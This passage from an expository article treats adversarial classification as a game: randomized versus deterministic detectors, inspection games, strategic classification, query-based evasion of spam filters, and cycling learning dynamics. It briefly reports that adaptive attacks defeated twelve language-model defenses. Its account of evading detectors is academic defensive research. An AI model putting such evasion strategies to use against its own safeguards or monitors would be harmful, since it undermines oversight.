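| Meunier and colleagues | Probabilities over a given set of classifiers | Probabilities over new positions for each input | None | Mixed, at least approximate |
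| Pydi and Jog | Any set of inputs to flag | A new distribution for each class | None | Pure |

### Mixing two detectors

Meunier and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an example that has three points. Half of all objects are harmless and have a reading of 0. A quarter are threats with a reading of −1, and the other quarter are threats with a reading of 1. The attacker can move any reading by up to 1. Detector f₁ flags readings below −0.5, and detector f₂ flags readings above 0.5.

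Without an attack, each detector misses half the threats, which gives an error of 1/4. Under attack, each has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker moves every threat to 0, where neither detector flags it, and moves every harmless object to the side that the detector flags.

If the defender instead tosses a fair coin to choose which detector to run, all the threats still pass. But the attacker must send each harmless object to −1 or 1 without knowing which detector is running, so it causes a false alarm only half the time. The risk falls to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

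The attacker has to randomize too. If it always sent harmless objects to 1, the defender could run only f₁ and cut its error to 1/2. If the attacker sends half of them each way, both detectors have an error of 3/4 and neither side can improve.

The general theorem covers any set of classifiers, such as all the networks with a given design. The loss must be bounded and measurable, and wherever it jumps as the input changes, it must take the higher value. The error rate of an ordinary two-class network meets these conditions if a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Meunier and colleagues prove that under these conditions the minimax theorem also holds for this infinite game, although the defender may be able to approach the lowest possible risk without reaching it. The proof works because the average loss is linear in each side's probabilities and the attacker's options form a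 compact, convex set.

The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may not, for example if a network's error keeps falling as its weights grow without limit. The theorem therefore guarantees only an approximate equilibrium. An exact one exists if the set of classifiers is finite, or if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is continuous in the parameters.

A loss that varies continuously with the parameters meets this last condition. Meunier and colleagues also tried a larger version of the example, with ten random linear classifiers and simulated data in which harmless objects clustered around one center and threats around two centers on either side. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2.

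### Letting the defender flag any region

In the three-point example, a detector that always answers "harmless" has a risk of only 1/2, because it misses every threat but never raises a false alarm. No other rule does better, even with randomizing, because the attacker can move every threat to 0, which makes threats and harmless objects equally common there. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

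Mixing f₁ and f₂ therefore helped only because the defender had no other detectors. A defender that could move a cut-off would do better to raise f₂'s from 0.5 to 1.5, which also gives a risk of 1/2.

Pydi and Jog let the defender flag any measurable set of inputs. For two classes in ordinary Euclidean space, they prove that a pure equilibrium always exists. In more general spaces where every two points have a midpoint, they prove that one exists at least approximately. Their Euclidean proof uses the inequality

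v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B),

where v(A) is the share of a class that the attacker can move into region A. Replacing two regions with their union and their intersection therefore never increases the total damage.

This makes randomizing unnecessary. Suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between flagging region A and flagging region B. Each input's chance of being flagged stays the same if the defender instead tosses the coin between A ∪ B and A ∩ B. Because A ∩ B lies inside A ∪ B, a harmless object that enters A ∩ B sets off both detectors, and a threat that leaves A ∪ B escapes both, so the attacker loses nothing by not seeing the coin. The risk of the original mixture is therefore the average of the risks of A ∪ B and A ∩ B, and the better of the two does at least as well as the mixture.

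For f₁ and f₂, the union flags every reading more than 0.5 from 0 and has a risk of 1. The intersection is empty, so the detector that uses it never raises an alarm and has a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the original mixture.

### When needless changes cost something

Pinot and colleagues give the attacker the payoff

error rate − λ × (share of inputs changed),

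with λ between 0 and 1. In another version, the attacker pays for the average distance moved. Either way, it changes an input only if this turns a correct label into a wrong one.

In the sensor example with a cut-off of 0, this attacker moves only the threats that read between 0 and 0.5 and the harmless objects that read between −0.5 and 0. It changes about 9 percent of all objects and still causes an error of 15.9 percent. After the attack, however, every reading between 0 and 0.5 comes from a harmless object, and every reading between −0.5 and 0 comes from a threat. If the defender swaps the labels of those two intervals, its error drops to 2.3 percent, and the attacker needs a new attack.

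The proof applies the same reasoning to other classifiers. The attacker removes from the strip just inside the boundary every input that belongs there, so the defender wants to relabel the strip. An attacker that faces no penalty for altering inputs can prevent this by also making the seemingly pointless move of shifting threats from between 0.5 and 1 into the interval below 0.5. That interval then still holds more threats than harmless objects, so the defender keeps the label. Pinot and colleagues consider such an equilibrium pathological because the attacker has to alter every input, including those it cannot get past the classifier.

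The 2020 model has both a budget and a penalty, so the penalty is enough to remove the pure equilibrium. Pydi and Jog explain the conflict by saying, incorrectly, that the penalty in that model replaces the budget.

Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic classifier h₁ in their game, some mixture does better. To build it, the defender finds the best attack on h₁, trains a second classifier h₂ as the best response to that attack, and uses h₁ with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ. The attacker then won't accept the penalty for an attack that fools only h₂, because the defender uses h₂ too rarely.

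Suppose λ is 0.1 in the three-point example. The detector that never raises an alarm still has a risk of 1/2, and the attacker leaves the threats at −1 and 1 because they pass anyway. The defender's best response is then to flag both readings. If the defender does so 5 percent of the time and flags nothing otherwise, any change gains the attacker at most 0.05 and incurs a penalty of 0.1. The attacker therefore changes nothing, and the error falls from 50 to 47.5 percent.

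With two classes and no limit on the regions the defender can flag, randomizing improves the defender's payoff in this game by at most λ. This is because randomizing has no benefit without the penalty, and the penalty changes the attacker's payoff by at most λ. Randomizing therefore helps such a defender little if λ is small. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) reach a compatible result for people who alter their own features to get a better label: the best randomized classifier is sometimes more accurate than the best deterministic one and never less accurate.

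### When a mixture beats its members

Real defenders can't choose any region they like. They choose among linear filters or networks of a certain size, and Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when mixing helps them. Their formula is

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

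For a given input, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool if it knew the draw, minus the highest probability of error the attacker can achieve with a single change to the input. The name comes from matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ.

In the three-point example, the attacker can fool either detector on a harmless object, but no single change fools both. The gap for harmless objects is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The gap for threats is zero, because moving them to 0 fools both detectors. The average gap is 1/4, which accounts for the fall in risk from 1 to 3/4.

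A mixture beats every available classifier if its average gap exceeds the difference between its members' average risk and the lowest risk of any single classifier. Adding a weak classifier to a good one can therefore increase the risk, even if no single change fools both. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that mixing never helps if the defender can use the union and the intersection of any two regions in its set.

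Linear classifiers don't meet that condition, because two half-planes usually overlap in a wedge, which isn't a half-plane. In an example from the 2023 paper, half the data is at one point and the other half is split equally among three points of the opposite class. No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two of them has a risk of 1/4. By the argument about unions and intersections, a deterministic detector that combines the two lines can match this, but its boundary has a corner, so it isn't linear.

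Running both classifiers and combining their answers takes twice as much computation as running one chosen at random. This is a practical reason to randomize, and it is why randomizing helped the defender in the two-detector game.

With more than two classes, randomizing can help even a defender that may use any classification rule. Suppose three equally common objects of different classes lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.8, and an attacker can move each object a distance of up to 1. The attacker can bring any two objects to the same point, but not all three. To protect an object, a deterministic classifier must give its label to every point the attacker can move it to. Some of those points can also be reached from each of the other two corners, so the classifier can protect only one object, and the risk is 2/3. A randomized classifier can lower the risk to 1/2 by choosing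 between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two objects can meet.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study such cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. They found three structural conditions that data concentrated on separate points must meet for randomizing to help.

### A promising mixture and a stronger attack

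Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one network with adversarial training and the other on images altered to fool the first. The mixture chose the first network with probability 0.8. With a budget of 8/255, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was 0.80 and the single network's was 0.83. The attacker in this test faced no penalty for changes within the budget, so the theorem about mixtures did not guarantee the improvement.

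The improvement disappeared in 2022. The 2020 attack was given the exact probabilities of the mixture and was designed to maximize the mixture's average loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this method can fail to find successful attacks even when the classifiers are linear.

For example, suppose a threat at (0, 0) faces two equally likely classifiers with scores x₁ + 0.9 and x₂ + 0.9. Each classifier flags positive scores, and the attacker can move the threat a distance of 1. Moving it to (−1, 0) makes the first score −0.1, so the threat passes half the time. But the average logistic loss is higher at about (−0.71, −0.71), where both scores are 0.19 and both classifiers flag the threat. An attacker that maximizes the average loss picks the second point and fails, so a tester using this attack would wrongly conclude that the mixture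 is robust.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the mixture's classifiers one at a time, searching for a change that fools the current classifier and keeping it if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. Against this attack, mixtures trained by the 2020 method did worse on CIFAR-10 than a single adversarially trained network, for all five network designs they compared.

So the 0.55 measures how well the mixture resisted a poorly suited attack. It does not refute the theorem, which assumes that both sides find their best responses. Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain from their mixtures, a little over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They also used a gradient attack adapted to mixtures, so even that gain may be an overestimate.

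### Removing the randomness

For two classes, a defender can turn any mixture into a deterministic classifier without increasing its adversarial risk. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture flags x. The deterministic classifier flags x whenever h(x) is greater than a fixed threshold t. The mixture is equivalent to drawing t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each input. Because the flagged regions for different thresholds are nested, the mixture's risk is the average of the risks over all thresholds, so at least one threshold has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

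The defender still has to find a good threshold. With f₁ and f₂, flagging an object when either detector responds gives a risk of 1, which is worse than the mixture's 3/4. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, similarly found that averaging the scores of several classifiers can produce a classifier that does worse under attack than any of them, while a random mixture never does worse than its worst member.

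The threshold method also works for classifiers that add random noise to each input. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of α can raise the error rate by at most

2Φ(α/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Noise four times as large as the budget limits the increase to 10 percentage points, but it also makes the input harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, their networks had an accuracy above 0.82 without an attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 for a budget of 0.5.

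A deterministic classifier gives the same input the same label every time, which is useful when someone may have to review a decision with serious consequences. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) developed a general procedure for making a randomized robust classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness. When they applied it to a network with randomly drawn filters, the deterministic version resisted several attacks better than the original.

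### A stable outcome can be a bad one

The defender's error may still be very high at an equilibrium. In the three-point example, the equilibrium error is 3/4 if the defender has only f₁ and f₂. If every possible detector is available, the error is 1/2, which the defender achieves by letting all threats through. Randomizing can't reduce the error below the minimum set by the data and the attacker's budget.

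The error at equilibrium is also an average over the defender's random draws. If a mixture stops a disguised vehicle half the time, an attacker who can retry may need only a few attempts to get one through.

The existence theorems also do not provide the defender's strategy. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a training algorithm whose idealized, continuous-time version converges to a mixed equilibrium. Training a real network takes finite steps, which this result does not cover, so a defender that uses the algorithm still has to test the trained defense against attacks designed for it.

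## Who moves last, and what each side knows

An attack designed for a particular defense is usually much stronger than a general one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defenses for language models by adapting their attacks to each one. The developers of most of these defenses had reported almost no successful attacks.

"Moving second" can mean that the attacker acts later, that it observes what the defender did, or that it can revise its attack more often than the defender revises its classifier. These advantages don't always occur together. A spammer who writes a message a week after the provider installs a filter, but knows nothing about that filter, has no more advantage than if both had acted at the same time. Studying last month's filter also helps the spammer little if the provider has since replaced it.

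In a zero-sum game with pure strategies, a side that sees its opponent's choice before making its own never does worse than if it had gone first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, express this with the inequality

max over μ of (min over θ of L(μ, θ)) ≤ min over θ of (max over μ of L(μ, θ)),

where L is the defender's loss, θ its classifier and μ the attacker's choice. The defender moves second on the left and first on the right. The two sides are equal only if the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, which the two-detector game doesn't. When the two sides' interests are not fully opposed, however, moving first can be better, because a commitment can change what the opponent wants to do.

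### An inspection game

Inspection games model an inspector with limited resources and someone who may break the rules. They grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. In an invented example, an attacker gains 1 if the attack goes undetected and loses 4 if the defender catches it. The defender loses 1 by inspecting, which always catches an attack in time, and loses 10 if an attack goes undetected. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

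| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1, −4 | −1, 0 |
| Don't inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender inspects 20 percent of the time, which makes the attacker's average gain from attacking 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The attacker attacks 10 percent of the time, so the defender loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average by not inspecting, the same as by inspecting. The defender's payoff is therefore −1.

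Now suppose the defender can commit to an inspection rate that the attacker knows. If the defender inspects just over 20 percent of the time, almost the same rate as before, the attacker does better by not attacking, so the attacks stop. The defender's average loss is then about 0.2, all of it from inspections.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. Arms inspectors rely on this kind of commitment. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspectors who announce their procedures in advance. They note that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party then obeys the rules, even if the inspectors sometimes raise false alarms.

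The attacker must know the odds of an inspection but not the result of each draw. If it could see when an inspection was under way, it would attack the other 80 percent of the time, and the defender would lose 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 on average. The defender would then do better to inspect every time and lose 1.

The commitment must also be credible. Once the attacks stop, the defender can save 0.2 by quietly ending the inspections, and an attacker who expects this will not be deterred. A published record of past inspections may help.

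A less accurate inspection must take place more often to deter the attacker, who stays away as long as the chance of being caught exceeds 20 percent. An inspection that catches half of the attacks it examines must therefore take place more than 40 percent of the time. If it catches fewer than one in five, no inspection rate deters this attacker.

### When the attacker leads

In some models, the attacker commits first. In Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton's *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010), the attacker chooses how to transform its data, then the defender observes the change and picks the classifier with the lowest misclassification cost. The attacker gains only from objects the classifier misses, and disguising an object reduces that gain. Each side knows the other's payoffs.

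One example is malware that sends spam from infected computers, which a defender can detect by counting the messages each computer sends. Suppose a network has 950 honest computers and 50 infected ones, and the defender loses 1 for each false alarm (these numbers are invented). The last column of the table gives the defender's loss if the infected computers send at the rate in that row and the defender doesn't flag them.

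| Messages per day | Honest computers at this rate | Loss from unflagged malware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 30 |
| 50 | 200 | 150 |
| 200 | 30 | 600 |

If the malware sends 200 messages a day, the defender flags every computer that sends that many, because 30 false alarms are a smaller loss than the 600 that flagging prevents. If the malware sends 50, flagging would cause 200 false alarms to prevent a loss of 150, so the defender flags nothing. The attacker therefore chooses 50, and the defender loses 150.

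The message count detected every infected computer at first, but it detects none at equilibrium. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use such equilibria to estimate whether a feature will stay useful in the long run before the defender pays to collect it. If the equilibrium is poor, the defender can add other features or make existing ones harder to fake. For instance, a lender can ask applicants who say they own a home for proof.

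*A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (Liu and Chawla, 2009) also studies a game with a leader and a follower. According to *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019), the attacker leads in this game too, but only the attacker's payoffs have to be known.

Brückner and Scheffer objected that in such models the attacker reveals how the data will change before the defender has to commit, which makes the defender's task too easy. The malware example supports their objection. Once the defender knows that the malware sends 50 messages, it can stop flagging computers that send 200 and avoid 30 false alarms. But an attacker that could still respond would then switch to 200. A defender that had to announce a fixed rule first would therefore do best to keep flagging those computers, and would lose 180 instead of 150.

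In their 2010 paper, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues let the attacker lead because the defender has already chosen its features and a first classifier before the game starts. The model describes how the defender retunes that classifier after seeing the data change. This order is reasonable if the attacker can't respond quickly to the retuning, so which side leads depends partly on how fast each can revise its choice.

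### Strategic classification and the speed of updates

The clearest results about speed come from strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their own features to get a better decision. These people need not be malicious. A loan applicant may open or close credit cards to raise a credit score, and a student may retake a test. In the standard model, which Geary and Gouk trace to work by Hardt and colleagues in 2016, a person with features x sees the classifier f and presents the features z that maximize

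f(z) − c(x, z),

where c is the cost of the change.

Suppose a loan is worth 50 to an applicant and each extra point of credit score costs 1. Anyone within 50 points of the cut-off will then raise their score to reach it. A lender that wants to approve only people whose original score is at least 600 should set the cut-off at 650. An applicant with an original score of 620 meets the lender's standard but must pay for 30 extra points to get the loan.

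The lender leads in this model because it sets a rule and applicants respond before the rule changes. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers should write the messages that best evade it. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the current filter matters little to them. They should choose the messages that will do best after the filter has been retrained on them, so in effect the spammers lead and the provider follows.

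Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

Their theorem covers a classifier's owner and its subjects when both learn over time. If one side updates much more slowly than the other, play approaches the Stackelberg outcome with the slower side as leader. The owner has to know roughly how fast the subjects adapt, and the subjects must do about as well on average as they would with the best fixed choice.

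Both sides can be better off when the subjects move first. In one of the paper's examples, a platform predicts a person's quality by multiplying a feature by a weight. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Without manipulation, the best weight is 1. Everyone wants a high prediction and can raise the feature by up to 2. If the platform commits first, everyone raises it by the full 2, so the platform's best weight is 0.2 and each person gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

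If the platform instead retrains quickly, it responds to a shift of m by choosing the weight 1/(1 + m²), and each person gains m/(1 + m²). This gain is largest at m = 1, because a larger shift would make the platform discount the feature too heavily. People raise the feature by only 1, the weight is 0.5 and each person gains 0.5. The platform's loss from manipulation, measured as half the squared error, falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

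This regression has no constant term. With one, the platform could subtract a shift that everyone makes. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove that in a logistic regression model where only people with the unfavorable label change their features, neither side does worse when the subjects lead. In simulations, both sides did better in this order when people could make large changes. The difference disappeared when the changes were small or when 90 percent of people already had the favorable label.

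Fast updates don't always help the defender. In the inspection game, suppose the defender adjusts its inspection rate much faster than the attacker changes its attack rate. If the attacker keeps its attack rate just below 10 percent, the defender's best response is never to inspect, and the defender loses almost 1 on average. It would lose only 0.2 if it kept its inspection rate slightly above 20 percent and waited for the attacker to adapt.

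### Learning a classifier by testing it

A follower can only respond to what it knows. Attackers rarely get a copy of the classifier, but many can submit inputs and see the labels. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much an attacker can learn this way. Their attacker looks for an input that passes at a cost within a chosen factor k of the minimum, without trying to reconstruct the whole classifier. The number of inputs it tests must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

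"Adversarial Learning" (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proves that an attacker facing a linear classifier with continuous features can get as close to the minimum cost as it likes. With yes-or-no features that are equally costly to change, it can get within a factor of 2 of the minimum. This is surprising because even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete in that case. Some other classifiers are much harder to learn. If only two inputs pass and the attacker knows the higher-cost one, it may have to try exponentially many inputs to find the other.

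Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker found no useful starting point in 16 percent of attempts against one filter and 28 percent against the other. In more than half of the remaining attempts, it found a disguise that cost at most 17 percent more than the minimum, and the worst cost 50 percent more. The attacker sent a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages in these attempts, depending on the filter and the list of words it could use.

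A provider might notice so many test messages, or retrain its filter before the attacker has finished. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about the current filter would still be useful after retraining.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier of a given type from labeled examples, an attacker who sees enough of that classifier's labels can efficiently learn to imitate it. The attacker can use the same learning method, with the classifier's labels in place of the true ones.

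Randomizing makes the imitation less accurate. If the defender uses one classifier with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, the best imitation is wrong on a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of inputs, where Δ is how often the two classifiers disagree. With a fair coin and classifiers that disagree on 10 percent of inputs, that share is 5 percent. It can't be large if both classifiers are good, because two classifiers that are each wrong 2 percent of the time disagree on at most 4 percent of inputs. Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually either toss a fair coin or always use the more accurate classifier. The coin is better against targeted attacks, and the single classifier is typically better against indiscriminate ones.

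### What secrecy is worth

In the two-detector game, the defender loses nothing by announcing the probability of using each detector, but loses a great deal by revealing which one it has drawn each time. In strategic classification, revealing the draw can help the learner. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) compares a learner's mistakes with those of the best single classifier in hindsight. The learner's extra mistakes may grow in proportion to the number of people if they don't know which classifier it has drawn, but need grow only with the square root of that number if the learner reveals the classifier and knows what changes each person can make.

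An invented example shows how openness can help. A university will accept results from only one of two exams. Qualified applicants can pass either exam but have time to take only one, and unqualified applicants can pass neither. If the university picks the exam at random and announces its choice, every qualified applicant passes. If it keeps the choice secret, half of them take the wrong exam. In the two-detector game, every vehicle is hostile, so the defender doesn't want any of them to adapt successfully.

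Geary and Gouk describe the price of opacity, a related measure from earlier work. It is the accuracy a classifier's owner loses when people have to estimate the rule instead of reading it, and it is considerable under some assumptions. Secrecy is therefore more useful to a military recognition system, where most of those who change their appearance are hostile, than to a lender, whose honest applicants also need to know the rule.

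### Unknown payoffs

Even a defender that keeps its classifier secret needs some idea of what the attacker wants. Adversarial risk analysis, the method behind the probabilistic spam filter of Naveiro and colleagues, replaces the assumption that both sides know each other's payoffs with the defender's own probabilities. To estimate how likely the spammer is to make each change, the defender draws values for the spammer's payoffs and beliefs many times, works out the best choice each time and counts how often each change comes out best. The probability of seeing a message x′ among spam is then

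P(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+) × P(the attacker turns x into x′).

Suppose the simulated spammer in the three-word filter example adds "seminar" in 60 percent of the draws and otherwise changes nothing. The defender now expects 230 spam messages with "prize" alone and 410 with "prize" and "seminar", against 30 legitimate messages of each kind. It blocks any message more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, so it should block both kinds. The other two kinds of message with "prize" fall below that ratio and pass.

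This filter catches 640 of the 1,000 spam messages whether or not the spammer adds "seminar". The adversary-aware filter catches 800 if the spammer adds the word but only 80 otherwise. The extra protection increases false alarms from 50 to 60.

A spammer who learned the new filter's rule could still get every message through by adding "lunch" instead. The defender gave that change a probability of zero, and the method protects only against behavior the defender has considered. Adversarial risk analysis finds one side's best decision given that side's beliefs, so the result need not be an equilibrium.

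### Learning what the opponent wants

A defender can also learn about its opponent from repeated play, but an opponent that knows this may try to mislead it. An attacker might avoid its preferred target for a while so that the defender moves its guards elsewhere. A theorem about pricing suggests that learning is useless against such behavior. If a buyer is as patient as the seller and its valuation never changes, no sequence of prices earns the seller more than the best fixed price, because the buyer can turn down good offers to get lower prices later.

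*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* shows that in randomly generated Stackelberg games, the probability that the leader can benefit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower plans ahead and is as patient as the leader. Pricing is an exception to this pattern. Computing the best policy is NP-hard, but in simulations a simpler policy that learns only during the first few rounds performed nearly as well.

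In these games, the follower's type never changes, and the leader knows how likely each type is and commits to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, the follower has more reason to hide its preferences, since the leader may exploit anything the follower reveals. A defender that wants a guarantee against the worst possible opponent, rather than a good average result, generally gains little from learning.

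### Retries

The detection rate of 0.608 at the equilibrium of the two-detector game applies to a single attempt. If the attacker can try again and attempts are free and independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.608ⁿ.

The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 39 percent with one attempt, 63 percent with two and 92 percent with five. To hold an attacker with five attempts to a 50 percent chance of success, the defender would need to detect each attempt with probability 0.87.

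The calculation assumes that the defender randomly draws a new detector for every attempt, as Geary and Gouk randomly draw a new classifier for each prediction. Keeping the same detector for a whole day would be worse for the defender. An attacker that tried each disguise once would then have a 71.5 percent chance of getting through at least once, compared with 63 percent for two attempts against newly drawn detectors.

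Retries are a serious problem only when the attacker loses little by failing. If the attacker gains 1 from a success and loses K from each failure, another attempt is worthwhile only if 0.392 is greater than 0.608K, or K is less than about 0.64. A spammer with free accounts loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message, while a crew that fails to hide its vehicle may not get a second attempt.

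## When attack and defense settle down and when they cycle

The theorem of Zrnic and colleagues predicts where play ends when one side adapts much more slowly than the other. When both sides adapt at similar speeds, they may never settle, even if the game has an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium of the two-detector game, each side uses its first option 5/12 of the time. But if each side always picks the best reply to the other's latest choice, a rule called best-response dynamics, they repeat the same cycle of disguises and detectors forever. The rule can't reach the mixed equilibrium because every reply is a single detector or a single disguise.

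### Having an equilibrium and reaching it

Economists have often defended the Nash equilibrium by arguing that experienced players will eventually reach it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that after seven decades nobody has found a rule that is easy to compute at each step and leads to an equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no rule can do so, but the proof relies on an unusual game and a strict definition of convergence. Under a looser definition such rules exist. The simplest is to pick an equilibrium and move straight toward it, but a player must already have found an equilibrium to follow that rule. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that an easy rule exists only if computing an equilibrium is itself easy, and most researchers doubt that it is.

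The prospects are better in zero-sum games, where no-regret learning leads to an equilibrium on average. A player's regret is the average payoff it would have received from the best fixed strategy in hindsight, minus the average payoff it actually received. A no-regret method brings this difference down to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponent does. One standard method gives each option a probability proportional to

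e^(η × the option's total payoff so far),

where the step size η determines how strongly the player reacts to past results.

Suppose both sides of the two-detector game learn this way, the average detection rate so far is D, and each side's regret is at most r. Then no detector would have found more than D + r of the vehicles against the attacker's past mix of disguises, and no disguise would have reduced detection below D − r against the defender's past mix of detectors. So if each side used its past frequencies as a mixed strategy, neither could gain more than 2r by switching to another strategy. As r approaches zero, these mixed strategies approach an equilibrium.

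Strategies can keep changing even when their averages settle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a large family of no-regret methods in continuous time. They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, play almost always keeps returning close to its starting point. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is in pure strategies. In the two-detector game, average detection would approach 0.608, but the rate on a particular day could be well above or below that. The average is enough for a defender that cares only about the total number of vehicles it finds, but it's less reassuring if the attacker can wait for a day when detection is low to send its most important convoy.

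### Why play rotates

The simplest example of this movement is a game in which the defender chooses a number x to make the product xy small and the attacker chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0. The two-detector game has the same form. If the defender runs the thermal detector with probability 5/12 + x and the attacker hides from it with probability 5/12 + y, the detection rate is

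73/120 − 1.2xy.

In gradient dynamics, each side repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves its own result fastest. With a step size of η, the rules for the basic game are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

The combined step (−ηy, ηx) is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point (x, y), so play circles the equilibrium instead of approaching it. By the Pythagorean theorem, each step also multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so the distance grows at any step size, though more slowly when the steps are smaller. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 65 percent in 100 steps, while play goes around the equilibrium about one and a half times.

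*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) compares these simultaneous steps with alternating ones, in which the attacker responds to the defender's new x. With alternating steps, the distance from the equilibrium stays within fixed limits but doesn't shrink to zero, while the average position approaches the equilibrium. The average spirals outward too when the steps are simultaneous. Averaging does work for simultaneous steps if each side's choices have fixed limits, as probabilities do, and the step size is small enough for the number of rounds.

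### Remedies that depend on the opponent

Gidel and colleagues wanted to stabilize the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates artificial data and a second, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real data. Averaging is of limited use for GANs because averaging the weights of several good deep networks may produce a bad one. A better remedy is the extragradient method, in which both sides take a trial step, calculate their gradients at the new point, then return to the starting point and use those gradients for the actual step. In the xy game, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, where η is the step size. This factor is less than 1 for any step size below 1.

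The extragradient method calculates two gradients per step. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, used a method called optimism, which needs only one new gradient per step. Each side moves by twice its current gradient minus its previous one, which anticipates the next turn in play. With η = 0.1, either method shortens the distance to equilibrium in the xy game by about 39 percent in 100 steps.

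Daskalakis and colleagues also trained a very small GAN whose generator only had to learn the average of a set of points. Ordinary gradient steps cycled, while optimistic steps converged. Training the discriminator several times for each generator step narrowed the cycle but did not end it. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) found in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that some optimistic methods can still take a very long time to settle because they don't forget old results quickly enough.

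In a GAN, one developer runs both networks and can choose how each learns, whereas a bank can't make fraudsters take extragradient steps. Optimistic methods also assume that the opponent's next move will resemble its last, which is reasonable if the opponent is using a similar gradual method but not if it is trying to be unpredictable.

An attacker who knows how the defender learns may also benefit from keeping play from settling down. Suppose the defender in the two-detector game always runs the detector that would have worked best against the last disguise. An attacker who alternates between insulation and panels then always uses the disguise that fools the current detector, and the average detection rate falls to 30 percent. A defender who ran the shape detector every time would detect 65 percent of the same vehicles, and would still detect 40 percent if the attacker responded by using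 panels every time.

A learner can limit this loss by adapting gradually. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied no-regret learners with a fixed step size η in zero-sum games over T rounds. An opponent who knows the learner's rule can earn more than the value of the game. It can play its equilibrium strategy and gain while the learner is still finding out which options are bad, which takes longer when η is small. Or it can alternate between strategies to keep the learner slightly behind, which earns more when η is large. The learner does best with a step size proportional to 1/√T. The opponent's total gain above the value of the game then grows only with √T, so its advantage per round approaches zero as T increases.

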